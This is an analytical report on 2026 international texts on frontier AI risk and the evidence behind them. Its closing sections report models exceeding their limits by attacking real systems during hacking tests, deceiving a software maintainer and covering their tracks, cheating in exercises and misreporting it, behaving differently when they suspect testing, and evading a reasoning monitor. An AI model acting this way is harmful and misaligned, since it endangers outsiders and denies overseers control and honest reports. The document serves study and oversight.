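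An October cyberattack shows why quick warnings matter. On 9 November, France accused Iran of attacking the refrigeration systems of about 700 French shops, which spoiled food and started fires in some of the equipment. The account in Open Magazine doesn't mention AI, but the problem would be similar if attackers used a frontier model. A Belgian supermarket with the same refrigeration system would want to hear about the attack within hours, before its own freezers failed.

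In this part, governments made their only firm promise as a separate group. They will offer secure and confidential channels to whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks, so that they can come forward without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This could be valuable because a worker may know that managers ignored a dangerous test result long before any outsider could find out.

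The promise is less useful to people who work in a country that did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to report a danger to a British or French official, but if her employer fired her for it, she would have to rely on American law for protection.

### The signatories

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of six countries on 9 November, of which only Canada and France belong to the G7. The Dutch list of 10 November added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of G7 members to four. Several news reports, including Stanciuc's on the evening of 10 November, used the shorter list.

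| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs | The same companies, except Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

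Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared from the list when Japan's government joined it. There is no public explanation. The company may have withdrawn, or the Dutch officials may have left it out by mistake. The civil society groups are probably missing because the Dutch list covers only heads of state and government and chief executives.

The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée version adds "verification", which means checking that participants keep their promises. The signatories didn't create a body to do this, so the addition may make little difference.

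Canada noted that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. No further signatures appear to have been announced by early December.

Chan named nine AI developers whose heads were due to attend the G7 leaders' lunch at Évian in June. All but Google DeepMind were on the first list of Paris Call signatories. Macron seems to have started with companies he already knew and then added Microsoft and Hugging Face.

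Some of the companies don't build frontier models. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images. The commitments on loss of control matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer to regulate, but it could benefit from the promise to make test results more accessible to countries in different regions.

### Absent governments and companies

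The United States, Germany and Italy are the G7 countries that did not sign. The EU is also missing from both lists. None is known to have given a public reason.

The lack of an American signature is more noticeable because Bessent was present. Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone), but that can't include the United States if a commitment means a signature. The Trump administration may prefer its own arrangements with AI companies, though there is no evidence that this was why it stayed out of the Paris Call. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) reported that large AI companies had signed a "moral" accord on self-control at the White House on 30 September.

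Germany's absence is harder to explain by opposition to the aims. In September its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked for compulsory testing. Ursula von der Leyen had also signed it for the European Commission. The reason may have been procedural, such as a late invitation or an unfinished approval in Berlin.

At an earlier AI summit in Paris, in February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", and a minister denied that it was siding with Washington, eWeek reported. Britain's decision to sign the Paris Call in 2026 without the Americans supports that denial.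 The Paris Call is also much closer to Britain's stated concern with security. China signed in 2025 but not in 2026.

Google and Meta also did not sign, and neither is known to have explained why. Google's absence is unlikely to mean it opposes all limits on AI. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

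### The efforts the Paris Call builds on

The signatories credited five earlier efforts with preparing the ground:

- The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's voluntary scheme for developers.
- The Frontier Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.
- The G7 meeting at Évian was the working lunch with AI companies on 17 June, on the theme of safe, rapid and effective deployment.
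- The United Nations Security Council met on AI on 23 September, part of what Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presented as an unprecedented series of events at the Council.
- The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is an appeal that a group of national leaders published on 21 September.

Under the Seoul commitments, governments and companies agreed that the 2025 Paris summit would define red lines for AI, meaning levels of risk that would require action, according to TVC News. The summit focused on economic opportunity instead, and the Paris Call, signed almost two years later, does not define red lines either.

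The Paris Call most closely resembles the September appeal, which cited recent cases of AI systems bypassing testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems as a reason for urgency. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Of the first six countries to join the Paris Call, all but France, the host, had signed the appeal.

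The leaders were more demanding in September, when they wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models reached certain levels of capability. Macron called for an international AI organisation on 25 September, with Pope Leo XIV beside him, as AFP's *IA* (2026) reported.

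The November text replaced compulsory testing before release with support for evaluation "where appropriate", and the institution with a possible "cooperation mechanism". The most likely explanation is that companies signed the second text and not the first. A president can demand compulsory tests alone, but it is harder to get a company such as OpenAI to sign that demand. In return for the softer wording, Macron got promises from some of the people who can switch the models off.

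### Critics and supporters

Stanciuc reported that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, argued that it has no means of enforcement. Before the signing, CeSIA had already argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to set red lines and verify that developers respect them.

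CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* also objected that AI developers assess their own models against limits they set themselves, whereas an outside body must certify a pressure cooker or a bag of cement before anyone can sell it in Europe. The Paris Call would improve on this if independent evaluation became routine. But an evaluator can report only that a model has, say, a one in ten chance of helping a novice through a dangerous step. Under the Paris Call, the developer will usually decide whether that chance is too high, unless a national authority has set a limit.

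Other AI safety specialists also supported the text. The Canadian list includes LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, and SaferAI, which works on risk management. They may still consider the text insufficient. A group that wants binding rules could reasonably endorse a voluntary text first, because companies that have publicly accepted independent evaluation will find it harder to argue later that such evaluation is impossible.

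Macron wrote, "There is a shared understanding of the situation. We must act together." He described the priorities as independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. His list summarises the headings fairly but leaves out the conditions under them.

The companies' pleas in December give the critics some support. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for strict limits three weeks after signing a voluntary text. One reason could be commercial, since a company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a law would apply to both.

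### Britain's plan for the G20

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Élysée meeting that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year and could raise the subject with the United States, China, Germany and Italy, the most important governments that did not sign in Paris.

The United States will preside over the G7 at the same time. If the US government has little interest in common standards, the G20 would give Britain another place to pursue them. But the G20 also works by consensus, and its members include Russia. Britain may find it easier to get agreement on how to test models than on what governments should do when a model fails a test.

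## How the wording of the five texts compares

The table lists the five texts in the order they appeared. The October column is based on 春夏冬's account and the last column on 日本時事新聞, so both are more reliable on content than on exact verbs. The "evaluation network" is the international network of government bodies that test advanced AI.

| | Digital ministers, May | Leaders, June | Chair's statement, October | Paris Call, 9 November | Foreign ministers, 11 November |
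| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who speaks | All the digital ministers | All the leaders | France, as chair | Nine governments and nine companies | All the foreign ministers |
| Did the US agree? | Yes | Yes | It attended, but didn't have to agree the wording | No | Yes |
| Risks named | Misuse, design flaws, cybersecurity flaws | "Potential risks" | Misuse, cybersecurity problems, loss of control | Misuse, misalignment, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Misuse |
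| Actors feared | Malicious actors | None named | Malicious actors | None named | Malicious states and non-state actors |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological | None | Chemical, biological, radiological | CBRN | CBRNE |
| Hacking and crime | Cyberattacks | None | Malicious cyber activity | Cyber misuse | Cyberattacks and crime |
| Main measures | Make risk assessments easier to compare | Discuss risks, share information | Steps developers could take, shared incident reports, perhaps a high-level group | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, alerts, whistleblower channels | Keep discussing |
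| Main bodies named | OECD, evaluation network, Hiroshima process | Finance ministers, central banks, Cyber Expert Group | Evaluation network, OECD, standards bodies, Hiroshima process, four G7 groups | Evaluation network, national authorities | Hiroshima process |
| Firmest undertaking | A promise of talks | A request for talks | None, only a record of talks | Commitments, several with conditions | A promise of more talks |

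In the three texts that the United States accepted, the closest thing to a warning about a model's own behaviour is the phrase "design flaws". The Paris Call discusses that danger much more openly, but it refers to "dangerous misuse" without mentioning who might be responsible, perhaps because it mostly describes work for developers and testers. A safeguard that stops a model explaining how to make a nerve agent is useful whether the person asking is a terrorist or a government chemist. Foreign ministers have to treat those two people very differently, and their declaration is the only one of the five texts that mentions states as possible attackers.

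### "Loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" is not known to appear in any text that all seven countries agreed in 2026. It isn't in the digital ministers' declaration or the leaders' paragraph on frontier models. The evidence for the foreign ministers' declaration is limited to two short press accounts, and neither includes the phrase.

Such accounts do omit words. For example, Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online* mentions "chemical and biological capabilities" in its summary of the May declaration but leaves out radiological ones. But a journalist is less likely to overlook a warning that people could lose control of AI. 日本時事新聞 put loss of control in a subheading of its report on the October statement, so it would probably have noticed the phrase if it had appeared again three weeks later.

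The October statement and the Paris Call describe the danger a little differently. In October, France wrote of unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris Call's signatories trace the danger to "growing autonomy or model misalignment". Autonomy can be dangerous even if a model has no bad aims. An agent with access to a company's bank account could misread an invoice and pay out a million euros before anyone looked. A misaligned model might read the invoice correctly and hide the payment. Testers can look for the first problem by watching how an agent handles long tasks alone. To find the second, they must also check whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

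The United States has accepted similar warnings before. The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 published in October 2023, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that developers should look for. Two days later, the United States joined 27 other countries and the EU in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control". Joe Biden was president then, but the Trump administration endorsed the Hiroshima process, which includes the code, again in May 2026, even though it has not agreed to the phrase "loss of control" in a G7 text this year.

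### From three kinds of weapon to five

The two November texts have longer lists of weapons than the May declaration and the October statement. The longer lists are probably not a sign that governments grew more worried over the year. France based the October statement partly on the May declaration, which would explain why those two lists match. The longer lists came from different people, who finished their texts within two days of each other.

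Nuclear weapons weren't a new concern either. The 2023 code of conduct lists all four CBRN risks and mentions that AI could lower the barriers for non-state actors. So the digital ministers left out something the G7 had already accepted. They may have thought AI made less difference there, since someone who wants a nuclear bomb still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. Or they may have regarded nuclear weapons as a matter for foreign ministries.

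The extra "E", for explosives, could matter to the people who test models. The Paris Call's common framework is meant to focus on misuse in "the cyber and CBRN domains", so a developer could follow it without checking whether a model gives good instructions for a truck bomb. The foreign ministers added explosives, but the Japanese summary of their passage does not mention testing, and nobody in Paris that week is known to have promised tests for explosives risks.

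"Crime" is even harder to turn into a test. A tester can check whether a model refuses to give a nerve agent recipe, but a fraudster may need only a polite letter about a late payment, which honest companies also request every day.

### "Inherently global"

The Paris Call says that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and that their opportunities and risks are "therefore inherently global". According to 春夏冬, the October statement makes the same argument and lists development, deployment and impact in the same order. French officials most likely reused their own sentence.

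In October, only the French presidency "recognised" that the risks were global. In November, nine governments, four of them G7 members, and nine companies said so. None of the three joint G7 texts is known to contain the phrase.

Describing the risks as inherently global makes it easier to argue that an international body should help manage them, even though the sentence sounds harmless. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. France wrote the sentence as the presidency's own view, so it could publish it without asking anyone else to accept it. There is no evidence that American officials objected to the sentence in October.

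### The need for American consent

No official is known to have publicly explained why the five texts differ, so any explanation has to be based on their wording, how the G7 handled other subjects, and a few remarks by ministers.

One explanation is that texts are narrower when the United States has to agree to them. If so, subjects it dislikes should be missing from the joint texts but appear in texts it cannot veto. As far as is known, all five texts fit this pattern for the phrase "loss of control", which appears in the chair's statement and the Paris Call but in none of the joint texts.

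The May and October texts are the best to compare, because the digital ministers of the same members met both times under the same presidency. In May they had to agree the wording and wrote "design flaws", while in October France could write the text itself and mentioned loss of control. Events may also have played a part, since national leaders in September cited recent cases of AI systems bypassing testing safeguards as a reason for urgency. But the foreign ministers also met after those cases, and the accounts of their passage mention only misuse.

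The word "safe" followed a similar course. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* said the May declaration emphasised "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI". Yet Digital Watch reported that Liz Kendall, Britain's science and technology secretary, said the same agreements included "ensuring AI is developed safely and responsibly". In October Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, was still offering to help build "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", the Hiroshima process's original phrase. If Britain and Japan were happy with the word, another member may have wanted it removed, though a drafter may simply have preferred "responsible".

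American influence is easier to document on other subjects. In April, the G7 environment ministers dropped climate change from their agenda to avoid friction with the United States, then adopted seven declarations on matters such as biodiversity and water pollution, according to Adnkronos' *G7 Ministers Adopt Environmental Declarations, Sidestep Climate* (2026). American reservations also weakened the digital ministers' passage on data centres in May. France could plausibly leave out a phrase on AI for the same reason, or never propose it.

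The G7 also has gentler ways to deal with disagreement. In the G7 Research Group's copy of a communiqué from this year, the development ministers ended by saying it reflected their consensus "without prejudice to complementary approaches by the G7 members". Members who wanted to do more could sign the common text and continue their own policies. The Paris Call does much the same for AI, except that the governments that wanted to say more used a separate document.

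The foreign ministers' list of dangers does not easily fit the simplest version of this explanation. The list needed American consent, but it covers more kinds of attacker and weapon than the chair's statement, which did not need it. The Évian paragraph is also much vaguer than the May declaration, although the United States had to accept both. Focus 2030, a French organisation that follows development policy, notes that the G7 members adopted the summit's declarations unanimously. The need for American consent seems to limit what the G7 writes about the models and their makers, but to leave it fairly free to write about criminals and hostile states.

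Even that is an inference. Four of the seven countries had accepted the phrase "loss of control" in the Paris Call by 10 November. Germany's chancellor and the president of the European Commission had signed the September appeal, which asked for compulsory testing, so they were unlikely to find the subject too alarming. That makes the United States a more likely source of any objection, but Italy or another member could have objected instead, or there may have been no objection because nobody suggested the phrase to the foreign ministers.

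### Each track's own business

Another explanation is that ministers write about their own ministries' work. If so, foreign ministers would write about hostile states, terrorism and weapons, digital ministers about developers and standards, and finance ministers about banks.

This fits the foreign ministers' additions. In March, their plans for the year included a drug-trafficking task force and the fifth "No Money for Terror" conference, according to France Diplomatie. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's text of the November declaration, they urged Iran to stop supporting "nonstate armed groups" and expressed concern about its involvement in "violent plots" in their countries. Ministers who regularly handle such cases have good reason to think of explosives and non-state actors when they discuss AI. They also regularly deal with nuclear weapons, especially in relation to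 Iran and North Korea.

The Évian paragraph fits less neatly, because leaders don't belong to one track and could have written about any danger. But they put it in a statement about economic growth, after a passage on keeping the monetary and financial system resilient, so the G7 finance ministers were the obvious people to ask. In the text on the Canadian prime minister's website, the leaders gave the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models as their reason for acting. iTnews described the finance ministers' work as an assessment of financial stability, productivity and labour markets. If the leaders had raised the same concern in a statement on defence, they might have given it to different officials.

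The G7 digital ministers' texts are the main difficulty for this explanation. In May the ministers included chemical and biological capabilities, which are not part of their usual work. Their work also can't explain why loss of control appeared in their October text but not in their May one, since it included testing models both times. It would also have been odd for them to leave the subject to another track in May, since no other track is better placed to deal with a model that resists its operators.

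So the division of work between the tracks probably explains what the foreign ministers added better than what they left out. If they left out loss of control because it isn't their work, officials could pass it to the digital track. But if they left it out because a member objects to it, another meeting won't help unless that member changes its mind.

### The length of the passage

The foreign ministers had 17 items to cover, and the leaders wrote only one paragraph about frontier models. Perhaps both groups had no room to say more. If so, a document devoted to AI should cover more risks, and in more detail, than a short passage does.

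The Évian paragraph and the Paris Call fit this pattern, as does the lack of measures in the foreign ministers' passage. It takes space to explain who should test a model, when, and what should happen if it fails. The Paris Call is a whole document on such questions and still leaves several open.

Lack of space is a poor reason for leaving out loss of control. The Paris Call covers it in four words, "including loss of control", and the foreign ministers mentioned five kinds of weapon as well as cyberattacks and crime. The digital ministers' three paragraphs on secure AI in May also covered cancer detection and government purchasing.

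The foreign ministers also partly chose the length. They gave Ukraine seven paragraphs because they had a lot to say about it and agreed on most of it. If they had agreed on how to test frontier models, they could have written a longer passage or published a separate statement, as they had on other subjects during the year. The passage may therefore be short because they disagreed, which makes it hard to separate length from the need for consent as an explanation.

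In the foreign ministers' case, all three probably mattered. Their usual work best explains why they mentioned explosives and non-state actors, and the length of the passage helps explain why they gave no details of any measures. The need for American consent is the best available explanation for why they didn't mention loss of control, but this is also where an official's account of the drafting would be most useful.

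### Whether the words lead to action

The G7 Research Group has tracked for decades whether governments keep their summit promises. Its analysts choose some of the leaders' commitments and score each member on each one: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent.

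Suppose the leaders promised to set up AI testing centres, and six of the eight members (counting the EU) had done so while the other two had only begun. The average would be 0.75, or about 88 per cent. If all eight had only begun, the result would be 50 per cent, which sounds as if half of them had failed even though none had.

Before a summit, the G7 Research Group also lists what the leaders ought to achieve. Its list for Évian had 83 goals in 15 subjects, including five goals on the digital economy, but no separate category for AI. After the summit, the group compares these goals with the summit's documents to see whether the leaders agreed on the right things. Its later compliance scores measure whether their governments did what the leaders had agreed.

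This system will cover little of the year's work on AI. The usual compliance reports deal with leaders' summits, so of the five texts only the Évian statement is an obvious candidate, and the analysts may choose other promises from it. They don't usually score ministers' declarations, and a chair's statement contains no collective promise to score. The Paris Call isn't a G7 text, so someone else would have to follow it up. The final scores normally appear shortly before the next summit, in 2027.

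Vague promises are also easy to keep. A government could get full marks for keeping the foreign ministers' promise of more talks by sending one official to a meeting in Tokyo in February. The Paris Call's signatories, by contrast, agreed to create a public repository of test results. If they published results from six companies but left out the three with the most capable models, a strict scorer might call that partial compliance. The foreign ministers would then score higher, although the signatories would have done far more to help people judge whether a model was safe.

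A high score doesn't show that the promise caused the action either. A government might have planned a testing programme long before the summit, then promised one because doing so required nothing extra. Analysts also rely largely on public information, which is a particular problem for AI security. If American officials quietly warned their British counterparts about a dangerous jailbreak, the promise to share information would have worked, but outsiders might never find out.

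The G7 has moved faster on this year's AI proposals when it could use an existing group. For example, the finance ministers held the discussion that the leaders wanted within four months of the request.

Proposals for something new have made less progress. There is still no sign of Macron's platform for democracies, and the high-level group was only an option in mid-November. Before creating it, the members would have to agree on who would belong to it and what kind of emergency would prompt it to meet.

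## The evidence for the risks the texts name

The foreign ministers warned that people could misuse frontier models for cyberattacks, crime and five kinds of weapon. The October chair's statement and the Paris Call also named loss of control as a risk. By late 2026 there was good public evidence that models could help hackers, and that they sometimes attacked real systems without being asked. There was much less evidence on weapons, and hardly any for some kinds.

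### Cyberattacks

A hacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to use it to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, was a leap forward in both skills. Sceptics thought this was exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

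Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of test tasks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons of the two models had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

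The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure because the available tests had become too easy. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use to help organisations secure their software, so they may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a code library that experts and other AI tools had already examined closely. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

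Some of the scores in the index came from the AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement, mainly in simulated attacks with many stages. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A large bank has staff who watch for intruders, so it is a harder target than a weakly protected test network.

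Some evidence also comes from real attacks. According to foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025 but cited real cases in 2026, such as state-level actors using AI for semi-autonomous attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic had described one such attack and blamed it on Chinese state hackers using Claude, but it published little technical data that outsiders could use to check its account.

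### The Binance theft and other crime

Around 29 October, less than two weeks before the foreign ministers met, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The thieves then moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. US agencies have repeatedly warned that such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

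How much AI helped the thieves is in dispute. According to Binance's investigation, they spent months preparing, which included using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is strong evidence for the ministers' separate complaint about North Korean cybercrime, but weak evidence that criminals need frontier models. It fits better with the October statement's concern about attacks on AI systems.

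"Crime" in the ministers' list also covers fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. Criminals clearly use AI, but faking a face takes specialised software rather than a frontier model. When fraudsters use a chatbot to write better emails, they leave little evidence of how much it helped.

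### Biological weapons

The best public experiment on biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

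Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure, even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

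The trial was much less informative than planned because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to do so. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. AI could therefore have had a fairly large effect even though the trial found no significant difference.

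The study is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, which newer models may get right. People have also become more used to working with AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, so they never showed a model their cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

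The work in the trial was also easier than it would be for a terrorist, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into one project. The trial tested only beginners, whereas the foreign ministers were worried about states strengthening weapons they already have. A government scientist might get much more out of a model than a student who can't tell when it is wrong.

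For newer models, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own judgements. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. A company may treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, so these judgements don't show how much a model would help a real attacker.

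### Chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons

No comparable public trial is known for the other four kinds of weapon. Hong and colleagues could use a harmless virus because much of the laboratory work is the same as for a dangerous one. It is harder to think of a safe substitute for a bomb, and few universities would let beginners practise making nerve agents. Governments may have classified results, which some of the foreign ministers may have seen, but outsiders can't assess them.

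Governments control the materials for nuclear and radiological weapons, and a chatbot can't supply them. A model could help a state's engineers with design or calculations, but there is no good public measure of how much it would help.

Explosives are different because the ingredients are easier to get, and at least one attack has been linked to a chatbot. Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel there in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. This is evidence that attackers consult chatbots, but the soldier may not have needed one, since people were making truck bombs long before AI.

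### Models that attacked real systems

Researchers can study unintended behaviour by looking at what models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

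In all four incidents, Anthropic was testing how well a model could hack. It told the model to break into a machine in a simulated network and fetch a piece of secret data. It also told the model that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a configuration error. Anthropic published its assessment of the models' behaviour in September.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
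| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public library, where 15 systems installed it, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly called it a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' systems | Took the internet for a complete replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
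| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. But when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond the assigned task.

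The British incident was worse on deception and contact between agents, the two points that had reassured Anthropic's readers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In ten of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

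In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

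Unlike Anthropic, the institute had connected the models to the internet on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, and hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

Researchers at the institute then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these in the notes, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered that an attack would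 harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. A developer who tests a model only by asking whether an attack would be wrong may therefore get the right answer from a model that would carry it out.

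Newer models behaved better, but it isn't clear why. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the cause is better training or models noticing that they are in a test. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the institute's replays, possibly in part because it suspected that researchers were checking its behaviour. If so, it may still attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

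The problem extends beyond Anthropic and beyond tests of hacking. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar) reports that an OpenAI test agent broke out of its closed environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The British institute found cheating in hacking exercises by all five of the leading models it checked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them didn't admit it when questioned. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and ordinary internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

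### How close the incidents came to loss of control

The 2026 incidents are good evidence that models can act against their operators' intentions, but much weaker evidence that operators can't stop them. People could stop the models once they noticed the problem. The British institute ended every run within an hour of its security alert.

Noticing the incidents took longer. The British incident went on from 25 to 28 July before unusual network traffic revealed it, and Anthropic found its January incident only in August. When Anthropic tested its newer monitoring systems on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated everything as simulated, based on the model's claims.

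Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's best guess is reassuring about the models of July but less so about later ones, since developers are working hardest to increase capability.

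### Whether the evidence justifies stressing misuse

Cyberattacks are the best-supported danger on the foreign ministers' list. Models have become much better at exploiting software flaws, and states and criminals have plenty of reasons to use them. The warning about crime is also sound, though it is hard to say how much frontier models add to crime. The biological warning is mostly precautionary, which is reasonable because an engineered epidemic could kill so many people and the only large trial is out of date. The warnings about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are also precautionary and have even less public evidence to support them. There is evidence that people have used models for help with explosives, but not that this has added much danger.

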